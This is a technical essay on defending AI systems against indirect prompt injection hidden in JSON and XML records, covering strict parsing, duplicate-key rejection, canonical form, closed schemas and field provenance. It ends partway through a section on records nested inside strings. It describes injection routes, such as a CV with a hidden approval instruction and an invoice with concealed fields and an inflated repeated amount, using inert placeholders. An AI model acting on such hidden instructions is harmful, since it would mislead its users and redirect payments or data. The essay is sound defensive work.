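# Schema allowlists, canonical form and field provenance as defences against hidden text in JSON and XML inputs to AI systems

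## How JSON and XML records reach a model, and where text can hide in them

JSON (JavaScript Object Notation) and XML (Extensible Markup Language) are text formats in which programs exchange records such as invoices, support tickets, product feeds and web service responses. AI systems built on large language models read many of these records, usually written by someone else. A record can contain hidden content, which is text that reaches the model but that the people responsible for the record do not see or expect and their checks do not catch. A model may mistake a sentence in a record for an instruction and act on it.

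Before the model reads a record, software can parse it strictly, admit only the fields named in a schema, restrict the characters in those fields, and rewrite the result in canonical form, the single agreed way of writing a given data value as bytes. If the software also logs these steps, an analyst can later tell which field a piece of text came from. How well these defences work depends on how the record reaches the model and who can write to it.

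### Two formats for the same record

In JSON, an object is a collection of name/value pairs between curly brackets. Programmers usually call each pair a field and its name a key. A value can be a string, a number, true, false, null, another object, or an array, which is an ordered list between square brackets. An invoice might look like this:

```json
{
  "invoice_id": "INV-2041",
  "supplier": { "name": "Northfield Paper Ltd" },
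  "amount": 1840.00,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "due_date": "2026-11-16",
  "memo": "Paper delivery, October"
}
```

XML puts each value between a pair of tags, and the tags together with their contents form an element:

```xml
<invoice>
  <invoice_id>INV-2041</invoice_id>
  <supplier><name>Northfield Paper Ltd</name></supplier>
  <amount>1840.00</amount>
  <currency>EUR</currency>
  <due_date>2026-11-16</due_date>
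  <memo>Paper delivery, October</memo>
</invoice>
```

A parser reads JSON or XML text and builds the data structure it describes. Serialising turns a data structure back into text. A schema describes, in machine-readable form, the fields a record may contain and the type of each.

Both formats separate structure from content by means of a few characters. Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, lists six structural characters for JSON: the four brackets, the colon and the comma. A string begins and ends with a quotation mark, and a quotation mark that belongs to the text itself needs an escape, usually a backslash in front of it. For XML, Bray, Paoli and colleagues (2008), in *Extensible Markup Language (XML) 1.0 (Fifth Edition)*, distinguish markup from character data, and a left angle bracket in ordinary character data has to appear in escaped form.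 (XML also has places for text that JSON lacks, comments and attributes among them.)

The standards differ in how strictly they require parsers to enforce these rules. An XML processor that meets a fatal error, such as tags that do not nest, must stop passing the document's content to the application in the normal way. A document with no fatal errors is well-formed, but it is valid only if it also meets further declared constraints. JSON is looser, in that Bray requires a program that writes JSON to follow the grammar strictly but permits a parser to accept extensions to it. TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, the parallel standard from the committee behind JavaScript, states that a conforming processor should not accept text that breaks the grammar. One reputable JSON parser can therefore accept text that another rejects.

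### Indirect prompt injection

A prompt is the text that a model receives before it answers. Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in data that a model reads while working for someone else, to change what the model does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text with an instruction to approve the application, and the model may follow it. The candidate has no access to the system and only writes the CV that it later reads. In a direct injection, the attacker types the prompt.

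*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent (a model that can call software tools) that finds this month's invoices among a set of files and emails their contents to the accounts department. In a naive design, one malicious file could make the agent read other files and send them to the attacker.

A parser treats a sentence in the quoted value of `memo` as data. If the string is properly escaped, no text inside it can close the string early and start a new field. But the model does not run a parser, so nothing in the format guarantees that the model will treat the sentence as data.

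OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers who connect models to tools, shows that the guarantee does not extend to tool results. The developer's code runs the tool and returns the result, typically as a string in whatever format the developer chooses, such as JSON, an error code or plain text. According to the guide, the model "will interpret that string as needed."

OpenAI's guide to harmony, the message format for its open-weight gpt-oss models, shows clearly what happens to the string next. In the guide's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model calls a weather function, and the function returns a small JSON object with two fields. The software then gives the model a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments and symbols that a model processes. It contains the system message, the developer's instructions, the user's question, the model's own reasoning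 and its function call, followed by the JSON object. Special tokens with reserved numbers mark where each message begins and ends, but the JSON object's brackets and quotation marks are ordinary content, like the words between them. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation for a widely used library of models, states the general rule that a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens."

Harmony ranks tool results last among its sources of text, below the system, the developer, the user and the model itself. The model learned to apply that ranking in training, so it tends to follow it but can't guarantee it as a parser could. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether role labels determine how a model represents text internally. They wrapped identical passages in different role labels and trained small classifiers, known as probes, to read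 the role from the model's internal state. When they then tested text whose label and style conflicted, the probes' readings mostly matched the style, so text that sounded like a user's request registered as one even under a tool label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least role confusion to 70% where they found the most. This is a correlation, but it fits the mechanism they propose.

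Escaping does not restore the boundary either. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, ran 5,760 trials on four older or smaller models to test whether the escaping that protects web pages also protects prompts. It helped only in part, because it rewrites the characters that matter in HTML and was not designed for prompts. The choice of model made far more difference. The attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the model carries out the injected goal, was 96% for GPT-4.1 mini without escaping and 94% with it, but practically zero for Claude Haiku 4.5.

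*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes between an injection being present in the input and the attack succeeding. Haiku's result also shows why this distinction is useful. Filters that work on the record address presence by removing text before any model processes it, so their effect on the input does not depend on which model receives the record.

David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. A parameterised query marks a value as data so that a database never executes it, but language models have no equivalent. He therefore wants designers to put more effort into fixed limits on what the system can do than into keeping malicious content away from the model. He also warns against blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can always find another wording. A schema avoids that weakness because it lists what may enter.

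### From received bytes to prompt

A careful system puts a record through eight steps.

1. A program receives the bytes, from a network connection or a file, and can keep an exact copy before anything changes them.
2. A parser turns the bytes into a data structure or rejects them.
3. A validator compares the structure with the schema. A closed schema admits only the fields it names, at every level, and any other field is an undeclared field.
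4. Projection builds a new record that holds only the permitted fields, instead of passing on the record received.
5. A character check goes through the remaining strings for characters that do not display or that imitate other characters.
6. A serialiser writes the new record out in canonical form.
7. The application places the resulting string in the prompt.
8. A log stores a provenance record for each value: its field path (an address such as `/supplier/name`), what the filter did with it, and where it went.

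Plenty of software does far less. In the worked example in OpenAI's guide, the code calls a function, serialises whatever comes back and gives it to the model, which is reasonable for a function that only returns a horoscope. The example's closed schema covers the arguments that the model sends to the function, but none of the five properties of a function definition describes the result. Developers therefore routinely constrain what the model sends, while the record that comes back, which a stranger may have written, can have any shape.

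Projection, which copies only the needed fields into a new object, probably removes the most text for the least effort. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, observed that tools often return more than the agent needs and that injections often sit in the surplus. In their example, an agent looks up a contact's email address and also receives a phone number, a postal address, a description and comments. The needed value has a predictable format, which an injected sentence rarely fits. Yu and colleagues used a language model to extract the needed values. Combined with a second check for text that triggers tool calls, this kept the average attack success rate below 1% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks with planted injections. However, the extracting model has to read the hostile text and could in principle obey it.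 Copying named fields with ordinary code avoids that risk.

A developer may parse and validate a record, find nothing wrong, and then put the original bytes in the prompt because they are already at hand. This undoes most of the work, because the checks covered only the parsed record and the prompt now contains whatever the parser skipped or merged. A similar gap exists when a tool server sends the same result as both structured data and plain text, and the application checks only the structured version.

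### Who can write into a record

Someone who supplies only a value has the narrowest access. If the software behind a web form escapes input correctly, a supplier who types a memo into the form controls the text of that string but cannot add a field or repeat a key. This is also the easiest position for most attackers to reach, because they can send an invoice without breaking into anything.

The operator of the tool or API (the interface through which one program requests data from another) produces the whole record, and can add fields, nest them at any depth, repeat them and choose the exact bytes. Even without bad intent, an operator can give other people a new way to put text in the record. A routine update that adds a customer-notes field to every response does this for whoever writes the notes, and the people who run the systems that consume the response may not notice for months.

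Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention the creator and the provider of third-party data. Many deployments also have a component in between, such as a gateway, a format converter, or a service that adds company details to each invoice before passing it on. This component receives the record after the operator sends it and can change anything the operator could. If the operator signs the record, the receiver can detect later changes, but a signature doesn't protect against an operator who signs a record that already contains hidden content.

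Sometimes one party holds two of these positions. A supplier who uploads a finished JSON file instead of filling in a form writes both the values and the structure. If the platform forwards that file unchanged, the supplier has the same control over the record as an operator.

### An invoice with five concealed items

Suppose a payment assistant fetches invoices from a supplier platform, reads them with a language model and prepares payments. A clerk approves each payment on a screen. The schema declares six fields: `invoice_id`, `supplier.name`, `amount`, `currency`, `due_date` and `memo`. The invoice that arrives looks like this, with inert placeholders in capitals where the concealed text would be:

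```json
{
  "invoice_id": "INV-2041",
  "supplier": {
    "name": "Northfield Paper Ltd[INVISIBLE CHARACTERS]",
    "remark": "[CONCEALED TEXT B]"
  },
  "amount": 1840.00,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "due_date": "2026-11-16",
  "memo": "Paper delivery, October. [INSTRUCTION-LIKE SENTENCE]",
  "amount": 18400.00,
  "processing_note": "[CONCEALED TEXT A]"
}
```

| Concealed item | Field path | Who can put it there |
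|---|---|---|
| Undeclared top-level field | `/processing_note` | Operator, or a component in between |
| Undeclared field nested in `supplier` | `/supplier/remark` | Operator, or a component in between |
| Repeated `amount` key | `/amount`, twice | Operator, or a component in between |
| Invisible characters | `/supplier/name` | Author of the value, and both of the others |
| Instruction-like sentence | `/memo` | Author of the value, and both of the others |

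The clerk's screen has no place for `processing_note` or `remark`, so neither appears. It shows only one of the two amounts, depending on the parser. The supplier's name looks normal. The screen may well display the memo in full, but the memo still counts as hidden content because the clerk expects a line about paper, may never read to the end, and has no reason to think that the sentence is addressed to a machine. If the assistant copies the received bytes into the prompt, the model gets all five.

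## Reading JSON one way and writing it back in canonical form

The invoice gives `amount` twice, first as 1840.00 and later as 18400.00, so the sum due depends on which parser reads it. A parser disagreement occurs when two programs read the same bytes as different data. As a result, a clerk may approve one sum while the payment software uses another.

### One text, several readings

The JSON standard, RFC 8259, leaves the matter open. (RFCs are the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, publishes its standards.) Under the standard, the names within an object "SHOULD be unique". In these documents SHOULD marks a recommendation and MUST a requirement. Bray warns that software behaves unpredictably when names repeat, and existing parsers handle the invoice in at least four ways:

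| What the parser does with a repeated key | Amount it reports |
|---|---|
| Keeps the last copy | 18400.00 |
| Keeps the first copy | 1840.00 |
| Keeps every copy | Both |
| Reports an error | None |

The weak wording dates from JSON's early years. Bray, who later edited the standard, wrote in *JSON Lesson* (2013) that he had only just learned that repeated keys were legal, and he asked people not to use them. In JavaScript, a later value overwrites an earlier one. A few months afterwards, Crockford (2013), the designer of JSON, wrote in *JSON Duplicate Keys* that in a perfect world the SHOULD in the rule against repeated keys would become MUST, "but we can't." He suggested that parsers should reject repeated keys, and that any parser that didn't must keep only the last copy. The standard adopted neither rule. Fótyék (2025), in *RFC Errata*, reported that even the recommendation contradicts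 the parallel standard from TC39. Andy Newton rejected the report a day later, so the wording remains unchanged.

A developer can still choose a stricter parser that rejects repeated keys. RFC 8259 requires parsers to accept every text that fits the JSON grammar, which allows repeated keys, but it also notes that some parsers reject them. TC39's standard is clearer because it lets a conforming processor restrict which grammatical texts it will process.

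Two keys can also collide without looking identical. Go programs often decode JSON into a structure with declared fields, and Go's original JSON package ignores letter case when it matches keys to those fields. `Amount` and `amount` then fill the same field, and the later one wins, while a JavaScript program keeps them as two separate fields. According to Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025), version 2 of the package drops both behaviours by default. JSON also allows any character in a string to be written as a numeric code, so `"\u0061mount"` is the same key as `"amount"`, and software that compares the raw text will miss the repetition.

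Parsers can read the same number differently because JSON sets no limit on the size or precision of numbers. Much software stores them as double-precision values, a 64-bit format that holds about 16 significant decimal digits. One parser may return 12345678901234567 unchanged, another may return 1.234567890123457e16, and a third may cut it down to 4294967296. NaN ("not a number") and Infinity are not legal JSON, but some parsers accept them. Some parsers also turn a legal number that is too large to store, such as 1.0e4096, into infinity, null, a string or an unrelated number.

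### How often parsers disagree

Researchers have found these differences in widely used libraries. *An Exploration of JSON Interoperability Vulnerabilities*, a 2021 survey by the security company Bishop Fox, covered 49 parsers. Seven of them, including libraries for Go, Java, C++, Elixir and Erlang, keep the first copy of a repeated key. Some parsers drop stray or invalid characters from a key, which can make two different keys identical. Every language in the survey had at least one parser with potentially risky behaviour. The parsers that come with a language tended to follow the standard most closely, but many were slow, so developers replace them with faster ones.

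That survey relied on manual tests, but Möller, Weißberg and colleagues (2024) automated the search in *Cross-Language Differential Testing of JSON Parsers*. Their program generated valid JSON texts and gave each one to 22 parsers in five programming languages. Each parser then wrote what it had read back out as JSON for comparison. No error-free parser exists to serve as a reference, so a vote among three of the parsers decided whether a difference was real. In 24 hours the program found 29,266 texts that the parsers read differently. The researchers sorted these into only eight classes, so many must share a cause.

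Only two groups of parsers agreed completely: eight libraries for C, C++ and Java, and the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. Parsers for the same language agreed no better than parsers for different ones, so writing everything in one language does not by itself protect a company.

Kivalo and Ginzboorg (*Cross-language fuzzing framework for JSON parsers*, 2026) tested 41 parsers from ten languages and two database engines, and found exploitable differences in 59.7% of parser pairs. This figure covers both malformed and ambiguous JSON, whereas Möller and colleagues used only valid texts, so it doesn't show that parsers have become worse. Kivalo and Ginzboorg also audited about 20 open-source projects and found three places where an attacker could get around an input check. In one, the attacker could bypass a schema check, depending on which server was behind it.

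These numbers cover the whole population of parsers, but a single payment system may contain only two or three. Its developers can compare how those parsers read the same difficult texts. They will have to repeat the test when a supplier or a colleague changes a library, because parser behaviour can easily change. In *Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects*, for example, Hatlen (2017) asked for MySQL to keep the last copy of a repeated key instead of the first, as it was then doing.

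### I-JSON and full recognition

Bray (2015), in *The I-JSON Message Format*, defined a stricter subset called I-JSON, short for Internet JSON, which removes most of the ambiguity:

- No object may contain the same key twice, and the comparison takes place after the parser has decoded any escapes.
- The text must use UTF-8, the most common way of writing Unicode characters as bytes.
- Keys and strings must not contain unpaired surrogates, which are halves of two-part character codes and mean nothing alone, or the code points that Unicode reserves as noncharacters.
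- Numbers should not need more range or precision than a double-precision value offers. A sender cannot expect a receiver to treat an integer beyond 9007199254740991 as exact, in either direction from zero.
- Numbers that need more precision should travel as strings.

A receiver may reject a message that breaks these rules, and a protocol can require it to. Bray also advises protocol designers to give the receiver a way to tell the sender what went wrong.

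I-JSON still treats keys that differ only in letter case as different, so a record with both `amount` and `Amount` passes, and a parser that ignores case will merge them. I-JSON also recommends that receivers ignore any field they do not recognise, which lets senders add fields without breaking older software. This is sensible for ordinary programs, because a field that the code never looks up has no effect. However, a model processes all the text in its prompt, so an unknown field can affect it unless an earlier step removes the field.

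Rejecting a faulty record outright follows a principle from language-theoretic security, which treats every input format as a formal language. A program should confirm that the whole input belongs to the language it accepts before acting on any part. For the invoice, nothing goes to the clerk's screen, the database or the model until the parser has read the whole input and found no repeated keys, invalid characters or text after the final bracket.

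The search for repeated keys has to happen inside the parser, because the evidence disappears afterwards. As Bishop Fox points out, a schema validator works on the parsed object, in which one amount may already have replaced the other. Python's standard parser keeps the last copy by default, but a programmer can supply a function that receives every pair in each object before the parser discards any:

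```python
import json

def unique_keys(pairs):
    keys = [key for key, value in pairs]
    if len(keys) != len(set(keys)):
        raise ValueError("repeated key")
    return dict(pairs)

def no_special_numbers(word):
    raise ValueError("not a JSON number: " + word)

record = json.loads(
    received.decode("utf-8"),
    object_pairs_hook=unique_keys,
    parse_constant=no_special_numbers,
)
```

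The first function runs on every object at every depth. The second rejects the words NaN and Infinity. A later step has to catch the faults that still get through, such as an escaped lone surrogate or the legal number 1e400, which Python silently turns into infinity.

When this code reads the invoice, it accepts the `supplier` object and then stops at the outer object, where `amount` appears twice. The payment assistant rejects the whole record, logs the reason and asks the supplier platform to send it again. It should not pick an amount itself, because either could be correct and the repetition suggests that some component along the way is faulty or hostile.

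Rejecting repeated keys means that a harmless bug at the platform can delay a payment, and anyone who can insert a repeated key can hold up invoices. For payments, this is usually better than paying ten times the sum due. In the example, the platform resends the invoice with a single `amount` of 1840.00, but the four other concealed items are still in it.

### The canonical form, step by step

Even a record with only one possible reading can be written in many ways, because spaces, key order and number formats can vary without changing the data. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, published as RFC 8785, defines a single agreed form. They designed it for hashes and digital signatures, which work only if both sides compute them over the same bytes. Its rules for strings and numbers come from ECMAScript, the formal specification of JavaScript. The document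 is informational, not an internet standard, but several open-source libraries implement it.

1. **Check the data.** The record must satisfy I-JSON, which excludes repeated keys. The software must stop with an error if it meets a lone surrogate, NaN or infinity, so this step catches the faults that the Python code let through.
2. **Sort the keys.** Every object has its keys in ascending order, including objects inside other objects and inside arrays. The items of an array stay where they are, since their order carries meaning.
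3. **Write the numbers.** Each number appears in ECMAScript's format, which uses the fewest digits that lead back to the same stored value. Thus 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. Very large and very small numbers keep an exponent, as in 1e+30.
4. **Write the strings.** Only the quotation mark, the backslash and the 32 ASCII control characters appear in escaped form. All other characters appear as themselves.
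5. **Leave out whitespace.** No spaces or line breaks remain between the parts of the record. Spaces inside a string are data and stay.
6. **Encode the result.** The text becomes a sequence of bytes in UTF-8.

The sorting step compares UTF-16 code units, the 16-bit numbers that JavaScript and Java use to store text. Most characters take one unit, but an emoji such as the grinning face takes two. Its first unit is D83D in hexadecimal, so it sorts before a rare Hebrew letter whose single unit is FB33. Sorting by UTF-8 bytes would reverse their order. Both methods give the same order for plain English letters, digits and underscores, and field names on invoices rarely contain anything else.

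Here is a small record before and after each step that changes it:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| As received | `{"b":1.0,"a":"\u0041","amount":1e2}` |
| Keys sorted | `{"a":"\u0041","amount":1e2,"b":1.0}` |
| Numbers rewritten | `{"a":"\u0041","amount":100,"b":1}` |
| Strings rewritten | `{"a":"A","amount":100,"b":1}` |

The key `a` precedes `amount` because a shorter name comes first when the longer one begins with it. The escape `\u0041` stands for the letter A, which needs no escape. The record had no whitespace to remove, and the final text takes 28 bytes in UTF-8. In practice, a program parses the record and writes new text from the parsed object instead of editing the original text, but the result is the same.

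Large integers can lose information in the process. A double-precision value has 53 binary digits of precision, so it can hold every integer up to 2<sup>53</sup>, which is 9007199254740992. From there to 2<sup>54</sup> it can hold only every second integer. The number 9007199254740993 is 2<sup>53</sup> + 1, exactly halfway between two values that it can hold, 2<sup>53</sup> and 2<sup>53</sup> + 2. The rounding rule for such ties picks the neighbour whose last binary digit is zero, which is 2<sup>53</sup>:

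```text
received:   {"account":9007199254740993}
canonical:  {"account":9007199254740992}
```

The last digit changes from 3 to 2, usually without an error, because the parser rounds the number before canonicalisation. Two account numbers that differ only in that digit would then have the same canonical text. A range check prevents this even after parsing, because every positive integer above the I-JSON limit rounds to 2<sup>53</sup> or more, which is still above the limit. The sender can avoid the problem by putting the account number in a string.

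Rundgren and colleagues also observe that applications would presumably not store money as floating-point numbers, because of rounding. In the invoice, 1840.00 merely becomes 1840, but a schema designer who wants to keep the two decimal places should declare `amount` as a string.

Some parsers convert a string that looks like a date or a large integer into a special type and write it back differently. In an example from RFC 8785, the string `"055"` comes back as `"55"`, and a timestamp gains three decimal places. The canonicaliser then gives the wrong result even though it has followed every rule. A program can avoid this by keeping such values as plain strings until after serialisation and converting them separately where it needs dates or integers.

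### Rejecting, rewriting and hashing

Developers use strict parsing and canonical form for three purposes, and serving one does not necessarily serve the others. The first is rejecting ambiguous input, such as the repeated `amount`, which needs only a strict parser. This prevents parts of the system from acting on different readings of the same record, but does not affect what text the system later puts in the prompt.

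The second purpose is to give the model a fresh serialisation of the parsed object instead of the bytes received. Bishop Fox built a small online shop that demonstrates the risk of forwarding the original bytes. Its cart service, written in Python, kept the last copy of a repeated quantity and checked the order against a schema, which it passed. The service then forwarded the original text to a payment service because writing it out again seemed unnecessary. The payment service, written in Go, kept the first copy, which was negative, so the customer paid $300 for goods worth $700. If the cart service had serialised and forwarded its parsed version, both services would have used the quantity that passed the schema check.

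With an AI system, the second reader is the model. It has no fixed rule for repeated keys and would see both amounts. It would also see text that the parser skipped. Comments are not part of JSON, yet Bishop Fox found 13 parsers that unexpectedly accept them. Such a parser can discard a comment without warning, but the comment is still in the original bytes. Some parsers also tolerate stray characters after the end of a record. A fresh serialisation contains only what is in the parsed object. It also turns escaped letters back into ordinary ones, so anyone who later searches the prompt for a word will find it even if the sender escaped some of its letters.

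Repeated keys still need to be rejected when JSON is rewritten, because some serialisers reproduce the ambiguity. The version of the C++ library rapidjson that Bishop Fox tested wrote both copies of a repeated key back out. The Java library json-iterator returned the first value when a program read the key but wrote the last value when it serialised the object. A program using json-iterator would therefore have checked the first value but sent the last one to the model.

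*Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) tested a comparable design for tool calls leaving a model. The design parses each call once, keeps only the approved fields, and passes on the resulting object, sealed in transit. It worked on all 7,412 test inputs, while strict schema validation alone failed on some.

The protection comes from writing the record anew, and would be much the same with the keys in another order. Canonical order ensures that equal records always produce the same prompt text, but it also makes the record harder for people to read. RFC 8785 gives the example of a postal address whose fields come out in the order address, city, name, state, zip, all on one line. A team that finds this awkward can show the clerk or a developer an indented version made from the same parsed object.

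The third purpose is to detect change. A cryptographic hash function turns any sequence of bytes into a short value that, for practical purposes, differs whenever the bytes differ. If the assistant hashed the raw text, a gateway that only reordered the fields would appear to have altered the invoice. Hashing the canonical form avoids this, because reordering leaves the hash unchanged, while a new due date still changes it. A digital signature adds a secret key, so that only the holder of the key can produce it. To sign a record, the sender canonicalises it, computes the signature and adds the signature to the record as an extra field. The receiver parses the record, removes the signature, canonicalises the rest and checks the signature against the result.

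Rundgren and colleagues require a receiver to check, in order, that the data satisfies I-JSON, that it follows the conventions of its setting, and that the signature is valid, and to stop if any check fails. A system that also removes fields through projection must verify the signature before removing them, because the sender signed the full record and the signature will not match a shorter one.

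A hash by itself shows only that two records are the same. Someone who can change both the invoice and the stored hash can hide the change. Because of the rounding problem, the two account numbers above would also have the same canonical hash. A record with a repeated key has no canonical form. To show later what the platform sent the first time, the assistant has to keep the original bytes or a separate hash of them.

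### What stays in the record

The canonical form of the resent invoice, with line breaks added for display, looks like this:

```text
{"amount":1840,"currency":"EUR","due_date":"2026-11-16",
"invoice_id":"INV-2041",
"memo":"Paper delivery, October. [INSTRUCTION-LIKE SENTENCE]",
"processing_note":"[CONCEALED TEXT A]",
"supplier":{"name":"Northfield Paper Ltd[INVISIBLE CHARACTERS]",
"remark":"[CONCEALED TEXT B]"}}
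```

All four remaining items are still there. Canonicalisation has moved `processing_note` to its alphabetical place, but it never removes a field. Canonical XML, the corresponding scheme for XML, likewise keeps undeclared elements. Canonicalisation also doesn't check what a string means, so the model can read the sentence in the memo as easily as before.

The invisible characters survive because JCS requires software to preserve the characters of a string exactly. For the same reason, JCS does not apply Unicode normalisation, which would convert characters that can be encoded in several ways to a single form. The letter é, for example, can be one character or an e followed by a separate accent. A security review for the IETF warned that field names that differ only in this way do not compare as equal. I-JSON accepts two such names as different keys, and canonical form keeps both, even though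 they look the same on a screen.

Every program that follows the rules will now read the same data from the invoice. That data includes two fields that the payment assistant never requested, `processing_note` and `supplier.remark`.

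## Closed JSON schemas: admitting only named fields

A schema can keep `processing_note` and `supplier.remark` away from the model only if its author closes it to unnamed fields. By default, JSON Schema, a widely used language for describing JSON records, accepts any field that a schema does not mention.

At least five drafts have described JSON Schema, and none became an RFC (IETF, *JSON Schema Working Group Charter*, 2026). The latest release is version 2020-12, but many tools still use older ones. Dusseault, Wright and Andrews have drafted a successor for the IETF, *JSON Schema* (2026). They warn developers not to adopt it yet, but a July 2026 post by the JSON Schema team calls it "little more than an edit of 2020-12", so the draft also describes how current validators should behave.

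### How a validator walks a record

A schema is itself a JSON object, and its keys are called keywords. Some keywords test a value, while others apply a smaller schema to part of the record. A first schema for the invoice could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "invoice_id": { "type": "string" },
    "supplier": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "name": { "type": "string" } },
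      "required": ["name"]
    },
    "amount": { "type": "number" },
    "currency": { "type": "string" },
    "due_date": { "type": "string" },
    "memo": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["invoice_id", "supplier", "amount",
               "currency", "due_date", "memo"]
}
```

The validator starts with the outermost schema and the whole record:

1. `type` tests whether the record is an object.
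2. `required` tests whether all six names are present.
3. `properties` looks for names that appear both in the record and in its own list, and applies the matching smaller schema to each value.
4. For `supplier`, the smaller schema has its own `type`, `properties` and `required`, so the validator repeats these steps one level down.
5. The record passes if every test passes.

The invoice passes with both undeclared fields in it, because no keyword in the schema checks them. As Dusseault and colleagues put it, an input can fail only a test that is in the schema. This default lets a sender add a field without breaking every receiver, but it also hides mistakes. A validator ignores keywords it doesn't recognise, so it drops a misspelled restriction without warning.

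A missing `type` has a similar effect. Most keywords apply to one type of value and accept all others. The schema `{ "maxLength": 60 }` rejects a string of 61 characters but accepts an array or object of any size. If the `supplier` schema had no `type`, a sender could replace the whole object with a long string, which would pass both `properties` and `required`.

### Closing every level

In JSON Schema, which calls fields properties, the keyword `additionalProperties` applies to the fields that `properties` does not name. Its value is a schema that each of those fields must satisfy. The value `false` is a schema that accepts nothing, so it rejects every additional field.

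Adding `"additionalProperties": false` at the end of the invoice schema makes the validator reject `processing_note`. It does not affect `remark`, because the rule covers only the fields of the outermost object. One of those fields is `supplier`, which the schema names, and the smaller schema for `supplier` is still open. It needs the same line:

```json
"supplier": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": { "name": { "type": "string" } },
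  "required": ["name"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

With both lines in place, the validator finds errors at `/processing_note` and `/supplier/remark`. It may stop after the first error if the developer requests only a yes-or-no result, so a team that wants to log every error has to request more detailed output.

Real invoices usually also contain an array of line items. The keyword `items` applies one schema to every entry, and that schema has to be closed too. The keyword `prefixItems` checks only the first few entries, one schema per position, and allows anything in later entries unless `items` is set to `false`.

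Tests that use only valid records won't reveal whether a schema is closed, because open and closed schemas both accept them. Developers can take a valid record, add one unknown field at each level of nesting in turn, and check that the validator rejects every version. This test also exposes misspelt schema keywords and validators too old to support the schema.

### Joining two closed schemas

Large organisations like to build schemas from shared parts. The keyword `allOf` joins them by requiring a record to satisfy every schema in a list. Suppose one team maintains a closed schema for identifying an invoice and another maintains one for payment terms:

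```json
{
  "allOf": [
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "invoice_id": { "type": "string" },
        "amount": { "type": "number" }
      },
      "required": ["invoice_id", "amount"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    },
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "currency": { "type": "string" },
        "due_date": { "type": "string" }
      },
      "required": ["currency", "due_date"],
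      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  ]
}
```

No record can pass, because the first schema requires `invoice_id` and the second rejects it as an additional field. Without the two `required` lines, only an empty object could pass.

*Elimination of annotation dependencies in validation for Modern JSON Schema* (Attouche, Baazizi and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the definition of `additionalProperties`, which takes into account only the keywords next to it in the same schema object. Splitting a schema into parts therefore changes its meaning. The result is safe because no record passes, but a developer under pressure may fix it by deleting both `additionalProperties` lines, which lets the record carry any extra field.

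One proper repair is to list all the fields again in a single closed schema. JSON Schema's *object*, a page of the official guide, shows this and a second repair, the keyword `unevaluatedProperties`. The validator keeps track of the fields that any of the joined schemas has successfully checked, and `unevaluatedProperties` applies to the rest:

```json
{
  "allOf": [
    { "properties": { "invoice_id": { "type": "string" },
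                      "amount": { "type": "number" } } },
    { "properties": { "currency": { "type": "string" },
                      "due_date": { "type": "string" } } }
  ],
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["invoice_id", "amount", "currency", "due_date"],
  "unevaluatedProperties": false
}
```

All four fields now count as checked, and any fifth field fails validation. The keyword can also permit a field conditionally, for example by allowing a department name only in a business address.

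`unevaluatedProperties` can fail unnoticed in two ways. First, it was introduced in 2019, so older validators ignore it as unknown and leave the record open. The OpenAPI Initiative's *Extension Field Registry* lists a substitute for versions 3.0 and earlier of OpenAPI, a common format for describing web APIs, but it works only in tools that support it. Second, the schema may include a shared part that contains `"additionalProperties": true`. This marks every field as checked and leaves `unevaluatedProperties` with nothing to reject, although it looks like a harmless statement of the default.

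Attouche and colleagues also proved that rewriting `unevaluatedProperties` with the older keywords can make a schema exponentially larger. But on more than 300 real schemas from GitHub, their method was fast and the schemas grew little. For a record with six fields, a single closed schema without `allOf` is easier to read and works in both old and new validators.

### Key names as text

Some objects are maps, in which the sender chooses the keys. An invoice might list taxes by rate:

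```json
"taxes": { "standard": 350.00, "reduced": 12.50 }
```

A schema author who doesn't know all the rates in advance may write `"additionalProperties": { "type": "number" }`. Every value then has to be a number, but a key can be any string, including a paragraph. The object `{ "[CONCEALED TEXT C]": 0 }` passes validation, and the model reads the key along with its value.

Dusseault and colleagues give an example of this kind, a `phone_numbers` object with strictly formatted numbers and unrestricted keys. Their alternative uses `patternProperties`, which applies a schema to every field whose name matches a regular expression (a compact notation for text patterns). Their expression, `_phone$`, matches any name that ends in `_phone`, which includes `office_phone` but also a long sentence with that ending. Regular expressions in JSON Schema can match anywhere in the text unless `^` ties them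 to the start and `$` to the end.

An example in the OpenAPI registry is even more permissive. Its invoice schema inherits a rule that allows any field whose name begins with `x-`, with any value. An operator could therefore rename `processing_note` to `x-processing_note` and get it past an otherwise closed schema.

The keyword `propertyNames` applies a schema to the names themselves. For a map with a known set of keys, an `enum`, which is a list of permitted values, removes the problem:

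```json
"taxes": {
  "type": "object",
  "propertyNames": { "enum": ["standard", "reduced", "zero"] },
  "additionalProperties": { "type": "number" }
}
```

If the keys are unpredictable, a pattern such as `^[a-z]{1,12}$` limits each one to a single short word. Many short words can still form a sentence, so the schema should also cap the number of fields with `maxProperties`. Alternatively, the record can be redesigned as an array of entries with the fixed keys `rate` and `amount`. The sender's wording then appears only in a value, where it is easier to restrict.

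### Records inside strings

A closed schema can also miss fields when a string contains a whole record of its own. Suppose the platform sends a declared field called `details`:

```json
"details": "{\"order\":\"PO-77\",\"note\":\"[CONCEALED TEXT D]\"}"
```

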